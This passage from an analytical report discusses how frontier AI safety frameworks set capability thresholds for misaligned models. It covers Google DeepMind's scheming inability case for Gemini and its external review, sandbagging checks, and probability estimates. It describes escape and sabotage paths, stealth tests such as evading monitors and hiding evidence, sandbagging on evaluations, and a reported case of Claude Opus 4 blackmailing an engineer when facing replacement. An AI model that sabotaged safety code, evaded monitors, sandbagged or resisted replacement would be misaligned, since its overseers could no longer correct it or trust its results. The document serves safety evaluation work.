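For loss of control, the threshold should cover what a misaligned model could do through its own actions, including deceiving people. The main candidate capabilities are autonomy, hacking, stealth and AI research. An analyst cannot simply copy a company's list of dangerous capabilities, because many entries concern help that a model gives to people. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for instance, covers a model that helps novices create known biological threats.

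OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to do serious harm, such as a cyberattack. It warns that a model with both this autonomy and hacking skill might bypass its sandboxes and monitoring, and so weaken OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Google DeepMind treats the combination of stealth and situational awareness as dangerous. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use details of the setting it is running in.

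AI research is the hardest of these to put into a clause. Several companies measure it by the pace of progress.

- Google DeepMind has a level for AI that people have used to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates.
- OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
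- Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning two years' progress in one. If the normal gain from computing power and better algorithms is ninefold a year, a doubling means an 81-fold gain. The AI must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase.

Anthropic revised the threshold's wording in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It decided that AI would not meet the threshold by keeping progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

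That may be reasonable for its purpose, but pace is a poor measure for the combined state because it becomes clear only after months of use, when a misaligned model would already have been at work. A model that writes most of a company's safety tests can also corrupt them whether or not the company is speeding up. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have other clauses based on replacing researchers. These describe an ability rather than a pace, but their thresholds are very high. Anthropic's requires models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model could probably sabotage research long before it could do all of it, so undetected sabotage needs its own, lower threshold.

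### Combining the abilities

Requiring only one of the four abilities would include a program that is excellent at finding software flaws but does nothing until a person runs it. Requiring all four would exclude a research assistant that can hide mistakes in safety tests but has little skill at hacking. Averaging the scores is no better, because a model with 90 for hacking and 10 for stealth gets the same result as one with 50 for each.

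Google DeepMind offers a better approach for its "critical capability levels", the thresholds around which it builds its framework. It traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. In the language of fault trees, an AND gate joins the abilities on each path and an OR gate joins the paths. A simple version for loss of control might have two:

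- Escape requires autonomy, hacking and stealth.
- Sabotage from inside a developer requires AI research and stealth.

The flaw-finding program would then fall below the threshold, and the research assistant would be above it.

Murray and colleagues argue that a capability too weak to cause concern by itself may become a concern when combined with another. Separate thresholds for each capability can miss this. A model slightly below the threshold for stealth might work so fast that nobody could react in time, even after detecting it. If evaluators test the whole sequence of actions, such as a complete simulated escape, they don't have to decide in advance how far one capability can make up for another.

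### A model, a system or a group

The same model can be above the threshold with tools and below it without them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that what these systems can do depends on prompting, tools and the other software around them. OpenAI's critical cybersecurity clause therefore refers to a "tool-augmented model". In *Path to Astra*, the company announced that its model Astra had reached the critical level and specified that Astra could do the work with the right tools and access.

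Google DeepMind defines a model by its main training run, so later versions usually count as the same model, but it retests new versions if they have gained enough ability. It also tries to test for the systems people are likely to build with the model. This is the right principle for the combined state of misalignment and dangerous capability, as long as "likely" covers the whole time the model will be in use. Analysts can then count individual models while judging each one's ability by the strongest system it will plausibly be part of.

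That system may be a group of agents. If one agent has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a network, then 100 agents acting independently have an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The real figure will be lower because copies of one model tend to fail together, and it also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose the agents try one at a time and have to stop once defenders notice a failed attempt. Their chance of ever succeeding is about 4 percent if defenders notice half of the failures, and 29 percent if they notice only one in twenty. A clause that requires success in half of all attempts would therefore miss a dangerous group whose failures rarely stop it from trying again. The threshold should specify how many agents and attempts the testers will allow, and whether detection ends the test.

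### How much margin to leave

A margin is the gap between the threshold and the lower score at which a developer starts to treat a model as if it had crossed the threshold. It has to cover any ability the tests failed to bring out and any growth before the next test. If scores are rising by 1.5 points a month, tests are four months apart, and better elicitation might add 5 points, the margin should be at least 1.5 × 4 + 5 = 11 points. With a threshold of 60, the developer would act at a score of 49 or lower.

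Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" mainly cover growth in capability. It sets them slightly below its critical levels so that a model does not reach one unnoticed between assessments, and it may move them or test more often if progress speeds up. Anthropic used to specify a sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure. It replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. This avoids false precision but makes it easier for a company to decide that a model it wants to release is far enough away.

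Anthropic also provides an example of a threshold that was too low. Its early policy required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt by itself. In 2024 the company decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. In the invented table above, lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 would triple the number of misaligned models counted while capturing 5 percent more of the risk. Analysts would also have to judge the alignment of all the other models between 40 and 60.

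With Astra, OpenAI was cautious in the other direction, restricting the model before confirming that it had reached the critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that level and paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Less than a month later, it concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. Waiting for proof would have left the model under weaker controls. But the pause also delayed research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that a significant number of research workloads connected with Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold later that month.

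Taken literally, "cannot rule out" could apply to almost any model, so the rule needs a probability cutoff. If a false alarm costs A and missing a dangerous model costs B, a developer should treat a model as above the capability threshold when the chance that it is exceeds A / (A + B). If a false alarm costs $20 million and a miss costs $2 billion in expected harm, the cutoff is about 1 percent. The same rule would distort a risk estimate, because a model with a 5 percent chance of being above the threshold might warrant full precautions, but an analyst estimating the number of capable models should count it as 0.05 rather than 1.

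### Capability alone or capability with propensity

Current texts define thresholds mainly by capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. It also quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories must define risk tiers by what a model can do and "may additionally incorporate model propensities, risk estimates, and/or other suitable metrics". The texts differ in where they address propensity.

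| Text | What brings a model under the rule | Where propensity comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | The decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Moderate autonomy and subterfuge, with heavy reliance on the system and extensive access | The argument that the system will not commit sabotage |
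| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | The definitions of two abilities still under research |
| EU Code of Practice | A tier based on capability | Optional, within the tier itself |

In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the levels for instrumental reasoning (here, reasoning that could help a model undermine human control) were exploratory and had no explicit rule for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 replaces them with a single level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches this level may still be acceptable if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The full procedure therefore comes close to assessing the combined state, although capability alone triggers it.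 The threshold is probably too low for estimating catastrophe, since Google DeepMind places it in a class meant for significant but less than severe harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability, which is a serious weakness when the test is what the company "cannot rule out".

Anthropic's category "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" can include systems that are not misaligned. Whether a system belongs depends on what it could do if something directed it toward sabotage, deliberately or not. The test also includes how much people rely on the system and what it can access, so it in effect combines capability with opportunity. Evidence that a model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage can then help to show that it is safe.

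OpenAI's framework requires a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High or Critical capability. It defines two of its research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, by a model's "ability and propensity" to do these things. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so these definitions may change.

The capability threshold for the combined state should exclude propensity, because misalignment is already a separate condition. Suppose a model sabotages its task in 5 percent of test runs. It might try every time and usually fail, or it might try in one run out of ten and succeed in half of its attempts. A combined score would be the same in both cases, but a model in the second case is far more capable. Testers can measure ability by instructing a model to attempt the sabotage, and propensity by counting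 how often it makes an attempt without instructions.

The EU Code would allow a company to make the combined state one of its tiers, with capability and propensity as separate conditions. But the Code also requires tiers to be measurable, which is fairly easy for hacking and very difficult for misalignment.

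## Showing that a model is below the threshold

Because misalignment is hard to measure, developers have mostly tried to rule out the combined state by testing capability. The combined state requires both conditions, so a deployed model below the capability threshold is not in it, whatever the model's aims. Google DeepMind uses this reasoning in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It accepts the risk from any model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm.

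This reasoning is valid only if every path to catastrophe requires the missing ability. In the simple fault tree for loss of control, escape requires autonomy, hacking and stealth, while sabotage from inside a developer requires AI research ability and stealth. A model without stealth can do neither, so showing that it lacks stealth is enough to show that it is below the threshold. A model that can't hack can't escape, but it might still sabotage research.

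In a third possible path, a careless operator gives an agent control of something vital and the agent does irreversible damage in the open. This path requires autonomy but not stealth, so the finding about stealth is no longer enough to show that the model is below the threshold. If the tree omits this path, testers could measure stealth perfectly and still wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold. A complete inability argument has to show that the model lacks at least one necessary ability on each path, though the missing ability can differ between paths.

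### Direct and indirect arguments

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a template for a safety case about one such path, in which a misaligned model used inside the company that developed it bribes, threatens, persuades or deceives employees into helping it. For example, an employee might copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server.

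The template allows two kinds of inability argument. In a direct argument, testers give the model the harmful task in a realistic setting and it fails. In an indirect argument, they show that the model lacks a skill the task requires. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest three such skills for manipulation: situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want and how they will react).

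They consider indirect arguments weaker because such arguments also assume that the listed skills cover every way of carrying out the attack. Strength in one skill can also make up for weakness in another. For example, a model that reads people well but plans badly might still manipulate somebody in a short conversation. They therefore recommend direct arguments where possible, with indirect ones as a supplement.

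Direct tests also have problems. A realistic manipulation test needs human subjects, and Dassanayake and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet tested whether a model could use manipulation to disable its oversight or steal its own weights. Even a direct test has to use a simulation or a smaller version of the harm, and someone has to argue that the result applies to the real catastrophe. An indirect test can sometimes cover more threats. If stealth is necessary for a dozen kinds of sabotage, one good set of stealth tests gives evidence about all of them, including some that nobody has thought to simulate.

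### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind published an indirect argument of this kind about scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives. The argument was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most advanced model for complex tasks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

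The argument's first premise is that a misaligned model used inside the company would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short on at least one of these. Phuong and colleagues concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

They based the first premise on three threats: sabotage of code, research and people's decisions. They also compared models with employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company. A model under similar oversight would therefore have to be as stealthy as those few people to do the same.

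The second premise rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In one, it works as a customer support agent that can close more tickets by breaking rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them. In others, the model has to hide the evidence of a covert action, get prohibited content past an automated monitor, or steer a person toward a bad decision.

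In one of the situational awareness tests, "Max Tokens", a configuration file limits how much the model can write at once, and the task needs a longer answer. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing the file.

Phuong and colleagues judged stealth by comparing the model with people doing the same tasks, and situational awareness by a fixed pass rate. The safety argument requires the model to fall short on only one of these two sets of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the hardest concealment tasks and didn't reliably solve the awareness tasks. Models did better on the decision test, where they swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time.

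### The external review

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for faults in the argument. They judged it by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. They praised the company for publishing the case and its tests, and attributed most of the gaps to the field being immature.

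Their most important objection is to the first premise. They point to two cases in which people caused enormous losses without hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both losses resulted from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls.

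The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its losses fell below the $1 billion threshold in Barrett and colleagues' definition of severe harm, which also covers more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Neither case shows that stealth is unnecessary for a *catastrophe*, because both were accidents that people noticed quickly and could repair. A misaligned model that openly caused an outage would give its operators the same chance to respond, so a catastrophe would require its first visible act to be irreversible or too fast for anyone to stop.

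In one of the more troubling paths to harm that the reviewers describe, a model writes much of the code for the company's safety tests and monitoring, and adds small weaknesses that a more capable successor later exploits. The reviewers think this would probably require situational awareness but generally not stealth, because people couldn't examine so much code closely. They rate the path's plausibility as low to moderate, but rising. The capability threshold needs a separate, lower clause for this kind of research sabotage.

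In another path, an employee gives the model too much access by mistake. For example, a researcher might run a test in a badly configured sandbox with a privileged account and an open internet connection. The model would then need hacking skill and long-range planning. Stealth and situational awareness would help but aren't necessary. The reviewers consider this path moderately plausible without extra safeguards.

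The surrounding software can also supply an ability that the model lacks. A model that cannot work out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions or in notes from earlier sessions. Software that breaks a job into many small steps may make each step of a harmful sequence look innocent. The reviewers represented the deployed system as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and found that Google DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model.

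Whether a model needs top human-level stealth depends on how closely people watch it, so the case that a model is below the threshold is partly a control argument, i.e. an argument that safeguards would stop a harmful attempt. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that companies might watch AI systems less closely than they watch employees, and that a model might act too fast for its overseers. The case therefore needs a fixed reference set of defences, as does a threshold defined in terms of defences, and the analyst has to check that the real defences are at least as strong.

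The reviewers were less critical of the evidence for the second premise. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. Most of the support came from two of the five stealth tests, hiding evidence and evading a monitor. Failure at the customer support task might show only that the model plans badly. The decision test and one other were weak evidence against the claim that the model lacks stealth.

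The reviewers reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. Nine of the eleven tests depend on whether the model realizes it has to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up over weeks of use. A situationally aware model could also fail because it handles tools poorly or gives up early.

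An example with invented numbers shows how the doubts combine. Suppose the testers are 90 percent sure that a model lacks the necessary stealth and 90 percent sure that it lacks the necessary awareness. If their errors are independent, they can be 99 percent sure that it lacks at least one. But a model that sandbagged would fail both sets of tests for the same reason, so their confidence could be as low as 90 percent. If they are also only 80 percent sure that severe harm requires both abilities, their confidence in the argument's conclusion falls to between 72 and 79 percent, and more testing could not raise it above 80 percent. The reviewers recommend that the developer show that the model lacks both abilities. This would protect against a path to severe harm that needs only one of them, but not against a path that needs neither.

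The top-level claim is also worded too broadly, since it covers any severe harm from a misaligned model while the argument covers only scheming. Google DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the case, or explain whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to its own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model could be below the threshold under one reading of these terms and above it under another.

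### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges that the company counted from the original five. The model made 50 attempts at the challenges, using software that let it reason step by step and reflect on its work. It did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on two awareness tasks, including one about reading logs, but often scored lower on the others, and much lower on one stealth task. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the relevant capability level.

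The company then relied on that conclusion to interpret a worrying result. Outside evaluators had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that this might affect users, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Under the combined definition, evidence of misalignment is supposed to count for less when the model is too weak to act on it. But the judgment that severe harm is very unlikely then depends entirely on the premise that Barrett and colleagues found least secure.

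More direct evidence supported the same conclusion. Outside evaluators tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. It did better than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. The evaluators thought it unlikely that the model, used inside the company, could cause a catastrophe this way on its own.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026 (*Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026). In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company described gains over Gemini 3 Pro on its misalignment tests, some of them impressive, but judged the new model too inconsistent to reach the level. He complains that the company published few details.

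A model's inconsistency offers little reassurance if nobody notices its failed attempts and it can try again. A developer that relies on inconsistency should report how often the model failed and how visible the failures were.

The argument holds about as well for Gemini 3 Pro as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the test results are similar and the doubt about whether every path requires both abilities remains. The argument is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro because that model's scores improved and outsiders have less to check. Phuong and colleagues limited the 2025 case to immediate successors within about four months, so it covers neither model, and every later model needs fresh evidence.

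### Designing a sound test

Testers should first write down the full claim, specifying the model, the tools it has, the defences it faces and the harm it could not cause. They should also decide what counts as passing before they see any scores. Otherwise, a developer that wants to release a model can find a reason to treat a worrying result as just below the threshold.

The next step is to elicit the model's abilities with the tools, time and computing power that a determined user would have. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its developer put into assessing them, so the tests should err on the side of caution. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

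Ordinary safety training can also hide an ability. A model that refuses to manipulate anybody will score zero on a manipulation test, no matter how well it could manipulate people. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that testers use a version of the model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, write prompts that get around its refusals, or train it further to bring the behaviour out.

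The last of these is a form of fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a set of sabotage tasks. The testers fine-tune it on worked solutions to other tasks, then test it again on tasks it hasn't seen. If a few dozen examples raise its score to 60 percent, it probably had most of the ability already. If the same rise takes many thousands of examples, the training may have taught it something new, in which case the higher score overstates what the deployed model can do. For an inability argument, using the higher score is safer unless there is good evidence that the training created the ability.

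Then the testers need enough attempts. Dassanayake and colleagues' example of a pass rule for direct arguments requires 99 percent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time on each task. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 99 percent confidence is 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest compatible success rate |
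|---|---|
| 10 | 37% |
| 50 | 8.8% |
| 200 | 2.3% |
| 4,603 | 0.1% |

The sample rule would therefore require about 4,600 straight failures on every task. This is feasible for an automated hacking test but very expensive for manipulation, where each attempt needs a person. Google DeepMind's manipulation study for Gemini 3 Pro had 610 participants, including the comparison group. Even a 0.1 percent success rate may be too high for a widely used model, since 10,000 attempts at that rate would produce about ten successes.

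Barrett and colleagues argue that testing a model from the outside can never be enough for the most critical systems. They say that safety engineers commonly have to show failure rates of around one in a billion, which would take 4.6 billion failed attempts by the method above. Their statistics are correct, but the comparison is a little unfair to capability tests, because succeeding at one step of a simulated attack is still a long way from causing a catastrophe. The limit on test success can therefore be much looser than the limit on catastrophe. The better reason to want other evidence is that a test may use the wrong task, in which case even thousands of attempts would reveal nothing about the model's ability to do the right one.

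The next step is to set a margin below the threshold. Google DeepMind's framework describes alert thresholds only for its critical levels, not for the lower level that covers stealth and situational awareness. The company does say it will test how close models are to that lower level.

An inability argument also needs an expiry date. The model's weights may stay the same, but people will give it better tools, longer memory and new permissions. Suppose a model scores 45 on a test with a threshold of 60, and the testers reserve 5 points for imperfect elicitation. If better tools add 2 points a month, the remaining 10 points will last five months. Trends in general ability, such as METR's time horizons, can help estimate the rate, but an unexpected advance could use up the margin in a week. The argument should also list events that would make it expire early, such as a new version, a wider deployment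 or a near miss.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to state which observed behaviour would invalidate the case. They point out that planning and situational awareness make a model more useful, so developers are working hard to add the abilities that the argument requires the model to lack. Google DeepMind's rule for retesting new versions is sensible, but it leaves the company to judge whether its own argument is still sound.

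The problem gets worse when another company builds on the model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They used the Gemini case as a ready-made component of the firm's own safety case. They withdrew the assumption about oversight that came with it and treated growth in capability before the claim expires as a separate challenge. They noted that AI developers do not currently supply customers with safety cases for this purpose.

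### Sandbagging and test awareness

Everything so far assumes that the model is trying. Barrett and colleagues object that Phuong and colleagues acknowledged the possibility of sandbagging but did nothing to rule it out. The omission matters most for tests of situational awareness, because a model with enough awareness to recognize such a test also has what it needs to fail on purpose. A low score could then mean either that the model has too little awareness to be dangerous or that it has enough to hide it. (This also complicates any estimate of the combined state's probability, since the misaligned models are the ones with a reason to look weak.)

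Dassanayake and colleagues report that some frontier models have recognized tests as tests and that some have sandbagged. They describe three ways to check.

- Testers run the same kind of task in many settings, with more or fewer signs that anyone is watching. If the score jumps when the signs disappear, the model was probably holding back.
- They add random noise to the model's weights and gradually increase it. A model that is doing its best should get steadily worse. One that is sandbagging often improves at first, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability.
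- They draw repeated answers from the model and force them to vary. The model then finds it harder to fail in a consistent way, and has to choose between doing badly at its ordinary work and revealing what it can do.

Dassanayake and colleagues caution that these checks don't yet give complete assurance. To judge how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model is sandbagging, a developer needs the check's detection rate, which it can estimate by training some models to sandbag and counting how many the check catches. If the check catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest models, a clean result lowers the chance that a new model is sandbagging from, for example, 10 percent to about 2.3 percent. If the check catches only 30 percent, the chance falls only to about 7.6 percent. Both figures assume that a model that learned to sandbag on its own is as easy to catch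 as one researchers trained to sandbag, which is probably optimistic.

Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning, where a plan to fail on purpose may show up. Google DeepMind found that 99.98 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85 percent appeared informative about the answer that followed. These results are encouraging, but a transcript can be comprehensible and informative without including everything that influenced the answer.

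*Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that Gemini sometimes takes undesired actions even after reasoning explicitly that its environment is contrived, and that this reasoning can make the actions more frequent. Gemini often treats the environment as a puzzle with an unconventional solution, like a hacking contest, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. These findings complicate the usual worry that a model will behave well whenever it suspects a test.

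A reader's comment on *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* similarly reports that removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the instructions reduced sabotage, and that awareness of the test made models act sometimes more safely and sometimes less safely. The commenter also notes that Gemini 3.1 showed more reasoning related to scheming than versions 3.0 and 2.5, and asks whether this is because the model is smarter, less aligned or playing a role.

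This confusion undermines tests of propensity more than tests of capability. A model that mistakes a sabotage test for a hacking contest will probably try hard to win, which is what testers want when they measure capability. But its attempt is poor evidence that it would sabotage real work. Dassanayake and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. That figure doesn't show how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real company, or whether the blackmail would work.

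An inability argument can fail if the model underperforms because it believes a high score will have unwelcome consequences, such as retraining or tighter restrictions. Testers should therefore vary what the model can infer about the test's purpose, as well as whether it can tell that it is being tested. If it scores 60 percent when the task looks like a contest and 15 percent when it looks like a safety assessment, the higher figure is the better estimate of its ability.

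### What a result allows a developer to claim

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails | After thorough elicitation, an upper limit on how often it can do the task | Whether it held back, and whether a path to catastrophe avoids the task |
| The model succeeds | It has the ability in at least one setting | Whether it has the other abilities on the path, and whether it would act without instructions |
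| The test is saturated, meaning the model solves nearly everything | The model can do almost all that the test demands | How much more it can do, and whether it is above the threshold |

A success is usually better evidence about a model's capability than a failure, because interpreting it requires no assumption about how hard the model tried. It can still be misleading if the model found a shortcut. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, but it used an unintended shortcut in two. Google DeepMind's experts examined the records, decided the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted both as successes.

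Gemini 2.5 models had solved only 6 of the 12 challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it past the alert threshold and left the test too close to saturation to support a claim that the model was below the critical level. Google DeepMind had prepared 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack in several stages. The model solved none of them from start to finish, so the company concluded that it remained below the critical level.

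Replacing a saturated test is reasonable, provided that the new test is closer to the real harm as well as harder. This one appears to be, since a serious attack requires several stages. The score of zero is also fairly strong evidence that the model can't solve the challenges, because Google DeepMind makes 10 to 200 attempts at each one and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. But a model that completes four stages out of five gets the same zero as one that can't begin. Scoring each stage separately would show how close the model is to succeeding, which a developer needs to know to set a margin.

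If a model saturates a test and there is no harder one, the developer loses its evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, though the result doesn't prove that the model has it. Google DeepMind's rule is then to record that it cannot rule out that the model has reached the capability level, and to apply safeguards accordingly. The developer now needs a safety case that doesn't rest on inability. Dassanayake and colleagues expect developers to turn first to control arguments and later, once models are too capable to control reliably, to arguments that a model wouldn't attempt the harm. They consider current methods for supporting the latter arguments largely insufficient.

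## Estimating the probability that both conditions hold

Tests seldom settle whether a model is misaligned or whether it is above the capability threshold, so the analyst usually has to work with probabilities. Write M for the event that a particular deployed model is misaligned, and C for the event that it is above the threshold. The probability of the combined state is then

P(M and C) = P(C) × P(M given C)

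where P(M given C) is the chance that the model is misaligned if it is above the threshold. If P(C) is 0.3 and a capable model has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, the joint probability is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, treats this rule as essential to every calculation about scenarios, because it accounts properly for any dependence between events. (It works only for probabilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) breaks the risk into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, but multiplying scores for such factors would not give the chance of anything.)

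A single model either is misaligned or isn't, so a 20 percent probability of misalignment describes the analyst's uncertainty about it. Paté-Cornell calls this kind of uncertainty epistemic and compares it to not knowing whether a die is balanced.

An analyst may well get P(M) from one team and P(C) from another, and learn nothing about how the two are related. Multiplying them is correct only if capable models are misaligned exactly as often as weak ones. Without that assumption, the joint probability can be anywhere between two limits:

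max(0, P(M) + P(C) − 1) ≤ P(M and C) ≤ min(P(M), P(C))

The upper limit is the smaller of the two probabilities, because both conditions can't hold more often than the less likely one does. The lower limit is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1, because the conditions must then overlap. If P(M) is 0.2 and P(C) is 0.3, the limits are 0 and 0.2.

That range is too wide to settle many decisions, but it narrows as models improve. Once P(C) reaches 0.95, the joint probability must be between 15 and 20 percent, so a mistake about dependence changes the estimate very little. Dependence matters most while nobody is sure whether models have crossed the threshold. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophe and that analysts don't have to restrict themselves to single probabilities. Someone who knows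 nothing about the dependence would do better to report both limits than 6 percent.

### Training as a common cause

Training can affect both a model's abilities and its aims. Suppose developers train half of their models heavily on long tasks, with a reward for finishing, and the other half only lightly. Of the heavily trained models, 50 percent are above the threshold, and 35 percent are misaligned because the reward sometimes went to cheating. Of the lightly trained models, 10 percent are above the threshold and 5 percent are misaligned. Within each half, the two conditions are independent.

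Across all the models, P(C) is still 0.3 and P(M) is still 0.2. But the joint probability is now 0.5 × (0.50 × 0.35) + 0.5 × (0.10 × 0.05), or 9 percent.

Dependence can also lower the joint probability. If developers concentrate their alignment work on the heavily trained models, so that 5 percent of those and 35 percent of the others are misaligned, the joint probability falls to 3 percent, while the overall P(C) and P(M) stay the same.

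The joint probability P(M and C) differs from the product P(M)P(C) by the covariance of M and C, the same kind of term that Wortman and colleagues found missing from core damage frequency. They argued that this term is never negative in a reactor. For AI it can be positive or negative, so an analyst who multiplies P(M) by P(C) does not know whether the result is too high or too low.

### A model that hides its ability

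Test results can make capability and misalignment dependent even if they were independent before the test. Suppose again that P(C) = 0.3 and P(M) = 0.2. Testers report "below threshold" for 95 percent of weak models and, through ordinary error, for 5 percent of capable aligned models. They also report it for 50 percent of capable misaligned models, because many of those deliberately underperform.

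The fourth column below gives the chance of each of the four kinds of model multiplied by the chance that a model of that kind gets a "below threshold" report. The last column gives each of these products divided by their total.

| Kind of model | Probability before the test | Chance of a "below threshold" report | Probability of both | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, aligned | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.532 | 75.2% |
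| Weak, misaligned | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.133 | 18.8% |
| Capable, aligned | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 1.7% |
| Capable, misaligned | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 4.2% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.707 | 100% |

The test result lowers the probability of the combined state only slightly, from 6 percent to 4.2 percent (0.030 / 0.707), even though the test detects the capability in 95 percent of aligned models that have it.

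Suppose the analyst updates the two conditions separately. The probability that the model is capable falls to (0.012 + 0.030) / 0.707, or 5.9 percent. The probability that it is misaligned rises to (0.133 + 0.030) / 0.707, or 23.1 percent, since misaligned models are more likely to get the report. Both figures are correct, but their product is 1.4 percent, a third of the true joint probability.

Multiplying the two probabilities fails because the conditions are no longer independent. The test has removed most of the capable aligned models but only half of the capable misaligned ones, so if the model is capable after all, the chance that it is misaligned is 0.030 / 0.042, or 71 percent. With that figure as P(M given C), the joint probability is 5.9 percent × 71 percent, or 4.2 percent again.

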